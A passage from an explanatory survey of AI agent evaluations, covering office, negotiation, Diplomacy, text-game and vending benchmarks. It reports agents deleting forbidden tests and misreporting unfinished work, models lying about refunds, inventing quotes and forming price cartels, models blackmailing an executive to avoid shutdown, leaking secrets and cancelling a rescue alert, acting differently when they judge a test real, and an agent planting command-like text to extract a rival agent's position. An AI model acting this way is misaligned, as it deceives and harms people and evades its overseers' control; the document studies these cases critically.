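Some tests failed because the agent didn't know a requirement, and giving it the full specification fixed many of those failures. But nearly every assignment seems to have contained at least one other requirement that the agent would have got wrong anyway, a problem that the missing information had hidden. Overly strict tests of minor details could produce a similar pattern, so the result alone doesn't prove that the agents were careless.

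On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question.

Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% failed in the implementation, even though Opus knew the requirement. In 49 runs, Opus stopped before finishing the assignment. It also reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of these (31%) failed their tests.

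Opus mostly knew whom to ask and could write a lot of working code, but it lacked a reliable list of what it still had to ask, build and check. The vending agents of 2025 failed in a more basic way, since they stopped doing useful work altogether. Opus kept working but lost track of individual obligations, and an agent that believes it has finished has no reason to go back to the ones it missed.

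The evidence is somewhat limited because it comes from different models. The researchers traced individual requirements only for Opus, but ran the experiment with complete requirements on Astra and Seed Evolving. Astra also classified the behaviour in Opus's runs, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues. Real colleagues might recover some of the lost requirements by reminding an agent about an unanswered question, or they might forget the question themselves.

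These findings are consistent with CoworkerBench, where agents did the technical work well but had trouble dealing with other people. Barres and colleagues deliberately made CoworkerBench's technical work easy. In SWE-CoWork it is hard, so an agent can deal with every colleague correctly and still deliver software that doesn't work.

### What the two headline figures measure

ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork both place an agent among simulated colleagues and give full credit only for complete success, so their scores may seem comparable.

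| | ORGWorld | SWE-CoWork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of an episode | A nine-hour simulated workday | One assignment, with an eight-hour limit |
| What colleagues contribute | Finished subtasks | Pieces of the requirements |
| What the agent must produce | Correct records in business systems, on time | A large addition to a real program |
| What counts as success | Every duty done and nothing prohibited | Every test passed |
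| Best rate of complete success | 69.6% | 7.9% |

ORGWorld's 69.6% and SWE-CoWork's 63% are easy to confuse. Fable 5.2 did everything right on 69.6% of days in ORGWorld. The SWE-CoWork figure is the share of target tests an agent passed, and it gives partial credit by counting tests passed in assignments the agent never completed.

Comparing 69.6% with 7.9% is no better, although both are all-or-nothing scores. Because errors compound, such a score depends heavily on how many things can go wrong in one episode, so the same agent could score well in one test and badly in the other. Updating a customer's record also takes different skills from adding 3,000 lines to an unfamiliar program, and different models lead the two tests.

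ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork also treat misconduct differently. In ORGWorld, an agent that takes a prohibited action loses the whole day, whereas success in SWE-CoWork depends on which tests the finished code passes. In SWE-CoWork, 94 assignments expressly forbade changes to existing tests, and agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them.

There is no human score to compare with either figure. Barres and colleagues did test professionals in the agent's role, and those who worked without an AI assistant got everything right on only 6.2% of workdays. They were new to the company, and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time, so people would surely do better in a job they knew. But the result is a reason not to assume that an ordinary employee would score close to 100% under such an all-or-nothing rule.

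## Negotiation and social worlds: goals that depend on others

The simulated colleagues in office worlds could be slow to answer, but most had nothing to gain from the agent's failure. In a negotiation, the other side has its own goal, and a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. Each side also has reason to hide what it would accept. The agent therefore has to infer what the other side wants and predict how it will respond, and a move that works on one opponent may fail on another.

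### What makes a deal good

A side's reservation value is what it would get by walking away and taking its best alternative. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, write this as $b_i$ for side $i$. If an agreement $\omega$ is worth $u_i(\omega)$ to that side, its surplus is

$$s_i(\omega) = u_i(\omega) - b_i$$

The zone of possible agreement contains every deal that gives both sides a positive surplus. If the zone is empty, the right outcome is no deal. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The Nash product is the product of the two sides' surpluses, $s_1 \times s_2$. For a given total surplus, it is highest when the two sides split that total equally.

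Suppose a café wants to buy a used coffee machine from a restaurant, and the two must agree on a price and a delivery date. The machine is worth $1,000 to the café this week but only $700 next month. Delivering this week costs the restaurant $100, because it has to rent a replacement. If the talks fail, the café can buy a different machine and come out $100 ahead, and the restaurant can sell to a dealer for $400.

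| Deal | Café's surplus | Restaurant's surplus | Total | Nash product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next month, $420 | $180 | $20 | $200 | 3,600 |
| This week, $700 | $200 | $200 | $400 | 40,000 |
| This week, $860 | $40 | $360 | $400 | 14,400 |
| This week, $950 | −$50 | $450 | $400 | outside the zone |

Although the café takes 90% of the surplus in the first deal, both sides would do better with the second, because early delivery is worth $300 to the café and costs the restaurant only $100. The third deal is lopsided but Pareto-efficient, because any change that helped the café would hurt the restaurant. The café should have rejected the fourth deal.

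A test that counts only agreements would treat all four deals as successes. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) shows that such a test can miss differences in how much surplus models obtain. Among models that reached a deal at least 97% of the time when one was possible, the benchmark's surplus measure ranged from 0.522 to 0.694, and the model that agreed most often, at 99.9%, scored lowest.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models and found that the models sometimes accepted deals that left them worse off, or failed to walk away when no worthwhile deal existed. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

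### From hats and balls to Diplomacy

An early bargaining test for neural networks, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), had two players chat about how to divide some books, hats and balls. The players valued the items differently, so both could gain by trading, but each saw only its own values. The researchers trained small networks on human conversations and then had them practise by bargaining with each other. Some learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want so they could later concede it.

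*Diplomacy* is much harder. In this board game, seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private and write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A player usually needs help from another player's army to capture territory, but the rules don't enforce promises to help.

In 2022, Meta's CICERO played *Diplomacy* about as well as people. It combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program and was trained extensively on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed CICERO's success mainly to better strategy and less to communication. Winning a game that involves a lot of talking is therefore weak evidence of negotiating skill.

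Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) tested general-purpose language models in negotiations among several parties, such as the groups with a stake in a building project. Each party had a secret score for every option on every issue, and should refuse any deal whose total fell below its minimum. The researchers could therefore check every combination of options to find the deals that enough parties should accept. In some versions, they told one party to be greedy or to sabotage the talks.

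### Models against business students

Zhu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from negotiation courses for business students. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a program converts the terms of any contract into a payoff for each side.

In one scenario, two sides negotiate a job offer, and both can gain by giving way on the issues they care about less. Pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the highest possible total surplus, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%. Zhu and colleagues then added a harness that made the model keep track of the other side's preferences and plan each round. With it, Opus 4.5's result rose to 90.3% and GPT-5's to 97.0%.

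When GPT-5 negotiated the price of a property with students, it took 60.3% of the surplus on average. The students always played the seller, however, so some of this advantage may have come from the role. In a job negotiation with several issues and varied roles, the students, who had just been coached in that kind of negotiation, took 53.8%, but their lead was not statistically significant.

These models are now about a year old, and later studies suggest that agents negotiate better when the underlying model is more capable or has been trained for the task. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, more capable models obtained more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts worse than no deal. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained to act as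 a buyer outscored models without that training that had up to a trillion parameters.

### A tournament with 180,000 negotiations

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) used the same model for every agent and varied the instructions. They held a contest in which 278 participants wrote prompts for 451 negotiating agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair.

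GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and dominance, such as firmness and pressing one's own interests. For agent $i$ in negotiation $j$, the researchers then estimated

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Warmth}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Dominance}_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is a result such as points earned, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the two ratings don't explain. A positive $\beta_1$ means that warmer agents tended to do better at the same level of dominance.

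Warmer agents earned more points, created more joint value and left the other side more satisfied because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points, and dominant agents earned more. If a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations for an average of 50 points, it averages 45 overall. A tough agent that closes 70% for an average of 60 points averages 42.

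Warmth may not have caused all of the difference, since people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Every agent was also bargaining with another copy of the same model, which may respond unusually well to politeness. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating anyway.

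Aggressive bargaining can also succeed. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and agents that calculate the odds of each offer succeeding. The calculating agents obtained the most surplus, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers. A player loses little from a rejection if they can soon make another offer, whereas a breakdown in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest meant no deal.

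One of the best agents at claiming value in that contest inserted text that looked like a command, which made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. This trick would hardly work on people. The best all-round agent analysed its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making any offers. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, according to an early analysis of the contest.

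### A market in which the first offer wins

An agent with many possible partners also has to choose among them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one.

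If customer $i$ accepts offer $j$, the result is

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

$P_j$ is the price, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the offer meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. $V_i$, the value of having every requirement met, is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a meal costs $16 on average, so $V_i$ is $32. An agent that pays $14 at a restaurant with the required outdoor seating earns $18 for its customer. An agent that pays $12 for the same meal at a restaurant without it loses $12 for its customer.

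When a perfect search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With ordinary search, increasing the list of results from three businesses to a hundred reduced the customers' total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found.

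The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They seldom chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The customer lost nothing by accepting the first offer if the offers were equally good. But an agent that generally accepts the first offer will miss better ones that arrive later, much as the agents in Everitt and colleagues' block world settled for one hasty measurement. This habit also gives businesses a reason to spend money on answering faster instead of cooking better.

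Fake awards and hidden instructions in sellers' descriptions also misled weaker models into paying, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models tested were from 2025, and the market didn't let agents learn from earlier purchases.

### Ordinary models play Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues wrote a harness that lets general-purpose models play *Diplomacy* without special training. It describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for each player. In the main test, the model plays France in 20 games, and the other six powers are all Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter open model. The game ends by 1925, and the score is

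$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

$Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year in which the player was eliminated, or the final year if it survived. $SC$ is the number of supply centres (territories that support armies) it holds. The last term rewards a winner for each year remaining. Judging by the published scores, years seem to count from 1900, so a model that survives to 1925 with ten centres but doesn't win would score 35.

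OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi K2 40.6 and Mistral Small 31.1. The first two scores are too close to rank, but o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1 when players could not send messages to negotiate. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to attack them, which would have lowered its score in games with negotiation.

Instructions could also change the results substantially. The models wasted many turns by ordering their armies to stay put. When a new prompt urged Devstral-Small to attack, its record as France rose from three wins in ten games to nine. The original win rate was therefore a poor measure of how well the model could play once its excessive caution was corrected.

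### Earning a stranger's trust

In CrucibleBench, a 2026 test, the agent's goal is to change what another character thinks of it. The setting is a small multi-user dungeon, a text world that many people can share over a network, although here the agent is the only player. According to the CrucibleBench paper, *Old Worlds for New Agents*, the world has 12 rooms, 14 items and four characters, and the agent can use seven kinds of command.

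In *MUD as AI evaluation and LLM judge distortion in ways*, each character has a trust score and a suspicion score from 0 to 100, which change in response to what the agent does and says. The characters remember these changes for the rest of the run. The agent has 50 turns to achieve one of two objectives, such as winning the trust of the town's Watch. The agent knows its objective, but the characters don't.

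In one run, GPT-5.4 picked up a signet ring in the barracks on turn 6. It told the captain of the Watch that it wanted to return a ring it had found, and asked whether the ring was his. The captain became friendlier, and on turn 8 the agent gave him the ring. On turn 14 it reminded him of this and asked him to recommend it for the Watch. His trust reached the required 75, and the agent succeeded with 36 turns left.

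CrucibleBench tested 13 models in 50 runs each. GPT-5.4 achieved its objective in 68% of its runs, and no other model exceeded 48%. OLMo 3.1 32B, a small open model, succeeded in 4%. In one run it spoke to guards who weren't there, tried to talk to a crystal, and spent its last 15 turns on the captain without success. Stronger models also got stuck in conversations, making at least eight attempts to talk to the same character in 14% to 66% of their runs, depending on the model.

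The overall ranking depends less on success than one might expect. It uses a five-point scale for four qualities, including how well the agent pursues its goal and adapts to the characters. A small language model, Gemini Flash Lite, labels the intent of the agent's remarks, and those labels affect part of the score. A second language model agreed with its labels between 21.7% and 84.8% of the time, depending on which agent was speaking. Removing the parts of the score that relied most on the labels changed the ranking considerably:

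| Model | Objective achieved | Rank with the labels | Rank without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | 7 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell furthest, belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the labels. Changing the score afterwards can't fully remove the labels' influence, because they also helped determine the characters' trust during the game. An agent could fail because the captain's program misread a reasonable remark, so even the success rates partly measure how well an agent suits these particular programmed characters.

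### Teams with a shared goal

Other agents can also make a task difficult when everyone wants the same result. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places 3 to 20 agents in a fantasy world and gives them a joint task with a limit of 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths make swords and an axe. The agents have different skills and start in different places. Each sees only its own surroundings, and they can share information only through messages. One command can carry out a whole fight or harvest, so the agents can concentrate on coordinating.

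In September 2026, the team running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the 100 main tasks, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 45.0%, GPT-5 mini with 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B with 20.0%. All four models in the main comparison were smaller or older than the leading models of the time, so the results do not show what a team of the strongest models could do. A month later, four Gemini 4 Argon agents beat *Minecraft* together.

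Shu and colleagues also measure how much of a team's effort contributed to the result. Starting from the action that completed the task, a language model works backwards through the rounds and marks every action that helped make a later marked action possible. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of marked actions and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all actions, then

$$\text{CCE} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

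In one task, a lumberjack delivered logs that two teammates needed for crafting. Of the team's 27 actions, 12 contributed to success, so its causal collaboration effectiveness (CCE) was 44.4%.

Shu and colleagues interpret Gemini's average of 0.320 as meaning that less than a third of its actions were useful. This is too harsh, because every failed task counts as zero. Gemini averaged 0.609 in the tasks it completed, and multiplying this by its 52% success rate gives almost exactly the published figure. Successful Gemini teams therefore put most of their actions to some use. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly more in its successful runs, 0.653, but succeeded less often.

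Comparisons with other set-ups, all using Gemini 3 Flash except the random one, show what the team gained from communicating:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team without messages, following a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team without messages or a shared plan | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| Team with a coordinator who sees every message | 60.0% |

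Most of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, the size of a subset Shu and colleagues used elsewhere. The ordinary team completed 19 tasks in that subset (54.3%). If the coordinator's team faced the same tasks, it completed 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit of sending messages at all is much larger. But sending more messages did not necessarily help. GPT-5 mini's teams averaged 44 per task and Gemini's only 11. In Gemini's runs, the most common communication error was sending an outdated or redundant message.

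The ordinary team also did much better than one agent with all the roles, perhaps partly because several agents can act in each round. Adding a teammate helps only if the extra work it can do outweighs the trouble of coordinating. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents working together on programming tasks succeeded less often than one agent doing both parts.

### How much the other player matters

An agent's average score in a social world depends on the mixture of others it meets. If $s(i,j)$ is agent $i$'s result with partner or opponent $j$, and $w_j$ is the share of its runs with that player, then

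$$\bar{s}(i) = \sum_j w_j\,s(i,j)$$

Changing the mix of sellers can reverse the ranking of two buyers, even if neither buyer changes. Suppose one buyer averages 80 points against soft sellers and 20 against hard ones, while another averages 60 and 50. With equal numbers of soft and hard sellers, the first buyer averages 50 overall and the second 55. If three sellers in four are soft, the first averages 65 and the second 57.5.

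*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) shows how large such effects can be on tasks that two agents must solve together. Two copies of Grok 3 mini succeeded 82% of the time, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 only 23%. A pair with one of each succeeded 82% or 57% of the time, depending on which model took which position. Sonnet 4 could therefore do much better with a different partner than with a copy of itself.

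Conversely, Mirakhor (2026) concludes that an agent's high scores with copies of itself can hide poor coordination, because agents with the same habits may never need to adapt to each other. Testing against fixed opponents has a similar weakness. Kimi K2 played *Diplomacy* aggressively against Devstral-Small but was much more restrained against stronger models, so its results as France don't show how it would do against stronger opponents. *DipLLM* (2025) likewise tested its specially trained *Diplomacy* agent against six copies of one older program.

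The effect is sometimes modest. Stanford HAI reports that in retail bargaining, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. A difference that small might not change a ranking of agents, but it would matter on a purchase as large as a house.

Zhu and colleagues try to separate an agent's skill from its opponents by having 13 models play each other in both roles. They then estimate a skill number $\theta$ for each model. Its expected share of the surplus against model $j$ is

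$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\gamma x+\phi)}}$$

where $\gamma x$ adjusts for who speaks first and $\phi$ for any advantage that comes with the role. If those adjustments are zero and a model's skill is 0.5 higher than its opponent's, it should get about 62% of the surplus. This makes the ranking fairer, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's skill against everyone. If a first model reliably beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, no set of skill numbers can reproduce all three results.

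*Agent Island* also ranks models by having them compete in a game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. A new model can always beat the current leader, so the test has no maximum score. But a model can drop in the ranking only because stronger opponents have joined.

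## How agents behave on the way to the goal

A score for reaching a goal generally doesn't reflect how the agent reached it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest, one of the best agents at claiming value tricked other agents into revealing their bargaining positions, and the points it won this way counted as much as points from honest bargaining.

Suppose a neighbour is sitting in the garden of the three-room world with the key in her coat. An agent could ask her for it, steal it, or threaten her until she hands it over. Each method leads to the coin and earns one point, so a designer who cares about the difference has to record the agent's conduct separately. This is fairly easy in a text world because every action passes through the simulator, which can log it. In ORGWorld, a single prohibited action fails the whole workday, so one verdict covers both conduct and success. Other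 worlds score harm separately.

### Labelling the harm in 25 games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, added such a score to the 25 Infocom games that TextQuests later used. A group of students learned the programming language Infocom used for its games, then spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every line where something morally significant could happen. Because the labels are tied to the code, the program can report a theft however the player phrases the command.

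Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and its degree of seriousness from 1 to 3. Murder has a degree of 3 and theft a degree of 2. If the agent attempts an act and fails, the degree drops by one, but never below 1, so attempted theft has a degree of 1.

The students labelled an act as bad if it had any bad aspect, even one that something else might outweigh. An act counted as bad if it was wrong under even one of several moral traditions, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics. This rule made labelling more consistent, but the score therefore doesn't separate justified harm from gratuitous harm.

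The points a game awards are a poor measure of whether a player acts morally. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives no points for helping an old man. Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs of all the games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

They also tried to give an agent an "artificial conscience". The agent, which used the small language model GPT-2 to suggest commands, learned by trial and error how valuable each command was. A second model, trained on moral judgements, then rated how immoral each command sounded. If $Q(c,a)$ is the learned value of command $a$ in situation $c$, and $f(a)$ is the immorality rating, the agent chose by the adjusted value

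$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \times \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

The last term is 10 if the second model's rating exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty of 10 is large enough to rule out nearly any command that receives it. Agents started at five different points in each game so that they would encounter more than the opening rooms.

| Agent | Harm to others per run | Share of available points | Harm per percentage point |
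| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among suggested commands | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| Trained agent | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Trained agent with conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Trained agent that can see the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced harm by 39% and barely lowered the agents' scores, so much of the harm it prevented wasn't needed to earn points. But these agents collected less than 4% of the points. The expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts and still have by far the highest total harm, which suggests that finishing the games requires some harm. An agent good enough to reach the puzzles that require it would have to choose between earning points and avoiding harm, a choice the 2021 agents hardly ever faced.

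### Harm scores in TextQuests

Phan and colleagues add up the degree of harm of each harmful action an agent takes in a game, then average the totals over the 25 games. In 2025, without clues, GPT-5 scored 17.2, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 19.1 and Grok 4 scored 30.4. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score, 7.4, but it also made the least progress, and an agent stuck in the first few rooms has few chances to do harm.

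Grok 4 seems to have done a good deal of harm that the games didn't require. OpenAI's o3 got almost exactly as far in the same number of commands, but its harm score was lower, at 18.7. However, each model played each game only once without clues.

A total also counts against an agent that stays alive longer. Suppose a reckless agent commits two thefts, attempts a third, and dies on its 50th command, while a more careful agent commits six thefts over 400 commands. The careful agent has the higher total even though it steals less often per command.

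| Agent | Total harm | Commands | Harm per 100 commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reckless | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Careful | 6 × 2 = 12 | 400 | 3 |

The careful agent's total harm is more than twice the other agent's, but it did harm less than a third as often. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when runs differ in length. When they extended runs without clues from 500 to 800 commands, GPT-5's total harm rose from 17.2 to 26.2, but its rate barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.3 per hundred commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total rose from 15.9 to 39.8 and its rate from 3.2 to 5.0, so its conduct did get worse.

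An agent can lower its rate of harm per command by typing "look" a few hundred times. Dividing harm by progress, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, removes that loophole but gives a different result. GPT-5's harm per percentage point of progress rose from 0.46 at 500 commands to 0.64 at 800, because it kept doing harm while making little further progress.

### Lies and cartels in the vending business

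Infocom's designers wrote thefts and killings into their games, but no one wrote fraud into Vending-Bench, where the agent is told to make money and is scored only on that. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said Andon Labs hadn't designed the test to provoke misconduct and first noticed it with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent has general tools such as e-mail, and dishonesty is sometimes profitable, as it is in real business.

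Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund and deceived suppliers about its purchase history, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines and can write to one another, it formed a price cartel. Futurism adds that it sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a large markup.

The Arena gives agents an incentive both to fix prices and to undercut the price they agreed on. In a July 2026 run that Reece (2026) describes, quoting TechCrunch, three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to charge at least $2.15, then set its own price at $2.14. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If 90 customers split evenly among three machines at $2.15, each machine makes $19.50. A machine that charges a cent less could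 sell all 90 bottles and make $57.60.

Andon Labs' reports show that the conduct of Claude models changed from one release to the next. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Andon Labs found no instance of the other practices it had seen in those models, such as lying about refunds or using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

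Opus 4.8's reasons for restraint were less reassuring. It turned down one cartel because joining was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. In another run, Opus 4.8 reasoned that coordinating prices was a business strategy because the simulation allowed messages between competitors, and it raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

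Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier conduct. Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a rival distributor to bargain with a supplier. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten, so the gap is at most weak evidence that Fable 5 is more collusive. Fable 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent other agents about six times as many messages as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of those messages that coordinated prices was also more than twice as high.

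Fable 5 often described its conduct as wrong before going ahead. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides what to refuse by how easily others could detect it, not by how much damage it does. Another possibility is that its training contained many clear examples of fraud and few of quiet price coordination.

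Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' findings that it also invented quotes and joined price-fixing schemes. It broke 11 truces with other agents, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved toward similar coordination.

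Honesty does not clearly explain why Opus 4.8, which behaved better than Opus 4.7, earned less. Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, and these failures have little to do with honesty. Petersson points out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. Fable 5 lied, as earlier models had, and still earned less than Opus 4.7.

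These accounts are mostly passages that Andon Labs selected from very long transcripts, so they show that the conduct occurs but give only a rough idea of how often.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in situations where only a harmful act seemed to serve the agent's goal, whereas a vending agent can always choose to run an honest business.

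The model plays Alex, an AI system that monitors e-mail at a fictional company and can send messages without anyone's approval. It learns from the inbox that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, will shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he is having an affair. The instructions don't mention blackmail. The model receives the e-mails as text along with its instructions, so the test is closer to a single hard decision than to a long series of actions.

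Anthropic varied two possible motives. In a goal conflict, the instructions told the model to serve American interests while the company was moving toward a global outlook. In a replacement threat, the company planned to switch the model off in favour of a newer one. A second scenario offered a different harmful act, sending confidential blueprints to a rival firm that claimed to share the model's goal. Some of the results, each from 100 runs, were as follows:

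| Model | Blackmail, conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking blueprints, conflict only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was a single run by Llama 4 Maverick.

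The models seem to have acted for different reasons. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone just to avoid replacement, but it did almost anything for its assigned goal. Opus 4 usually blackmailed even when the e-mails said its successor would have exactly the same priorities. Some models in that condition wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others distrusted the claim about the successor. Anthropic suspects a mixture of motives.

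The content of the goal mattered too. Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. Forbidding the harmful acts reduced them but did not eliminate them. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and one against disclosing confidential information cut its leak rate from 96% to 75%.

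In a more extreme version, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the ten models in this experiment canceled it in at least half their runs, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models. The 2026 vending runs show that newer models still sometimes choose to deceive, but those runs involve much milder acts and no comparable dilemma.

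### Did the scenario force the result?

Critics can fairly object that the researchers designed the scenario to elicit misbehavior. The e-mails imply that colleagues have already tried to change Johnson's mind, that the board is out of reach, and that his possible successors agree with him. Anthropic also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and it acknowledges a "Chekhov's gun" effect. A gun shown early in a story usually goes off later, and a model that finds an affair in a short pile of e-mails may likewise treat it as something meant to be used.

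Anthropic replies that the test was meant to give early warning of possible failures, not to estimate how often models resort to blackmail. It knew of no such case in real use at the time, and found that models preferred ethical options when they had any. It adds that models from other companies also misbehaved at high rates, although it had not adjusted the prompts for them.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the instructions asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model said the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs. It used blackmail in 55.1% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was in an evaluation. Anthropic infers that more realistic scenarios might produce more blackmail.

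That inference is weak because, as Anthropic admits, what a model writes about its situation may not reflect why it acts. A model already inclined to threaten Johnson might also be more likely to call the situation real. Raising the question of whether the situation was real also changed behaviour. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it gave no answer, the overall blackmail rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or more without the question.

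### What harm inside a fiction shows

An agent that causes harm in a text world could be showing a disposition, meaning a tendency that would also appear in similar real situations. It could also be role-playing competently, by continuing a thriller the way thrillers usually go, or following the premises of a game whose rules reward harm. Similarly, people can bluff at poker without being liars and rob a house in *Zork* without doing anything wrong.

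Obedience explains a lot of the harm models do in the Infocom games. TextQuests instructs them to finish the game, and the games require some thefts and killings. Obedience doesn't explain why Grok 4 did so much more harm than o3 for the same progress, but Grok 4 might just have been trying more commands to see what happened.

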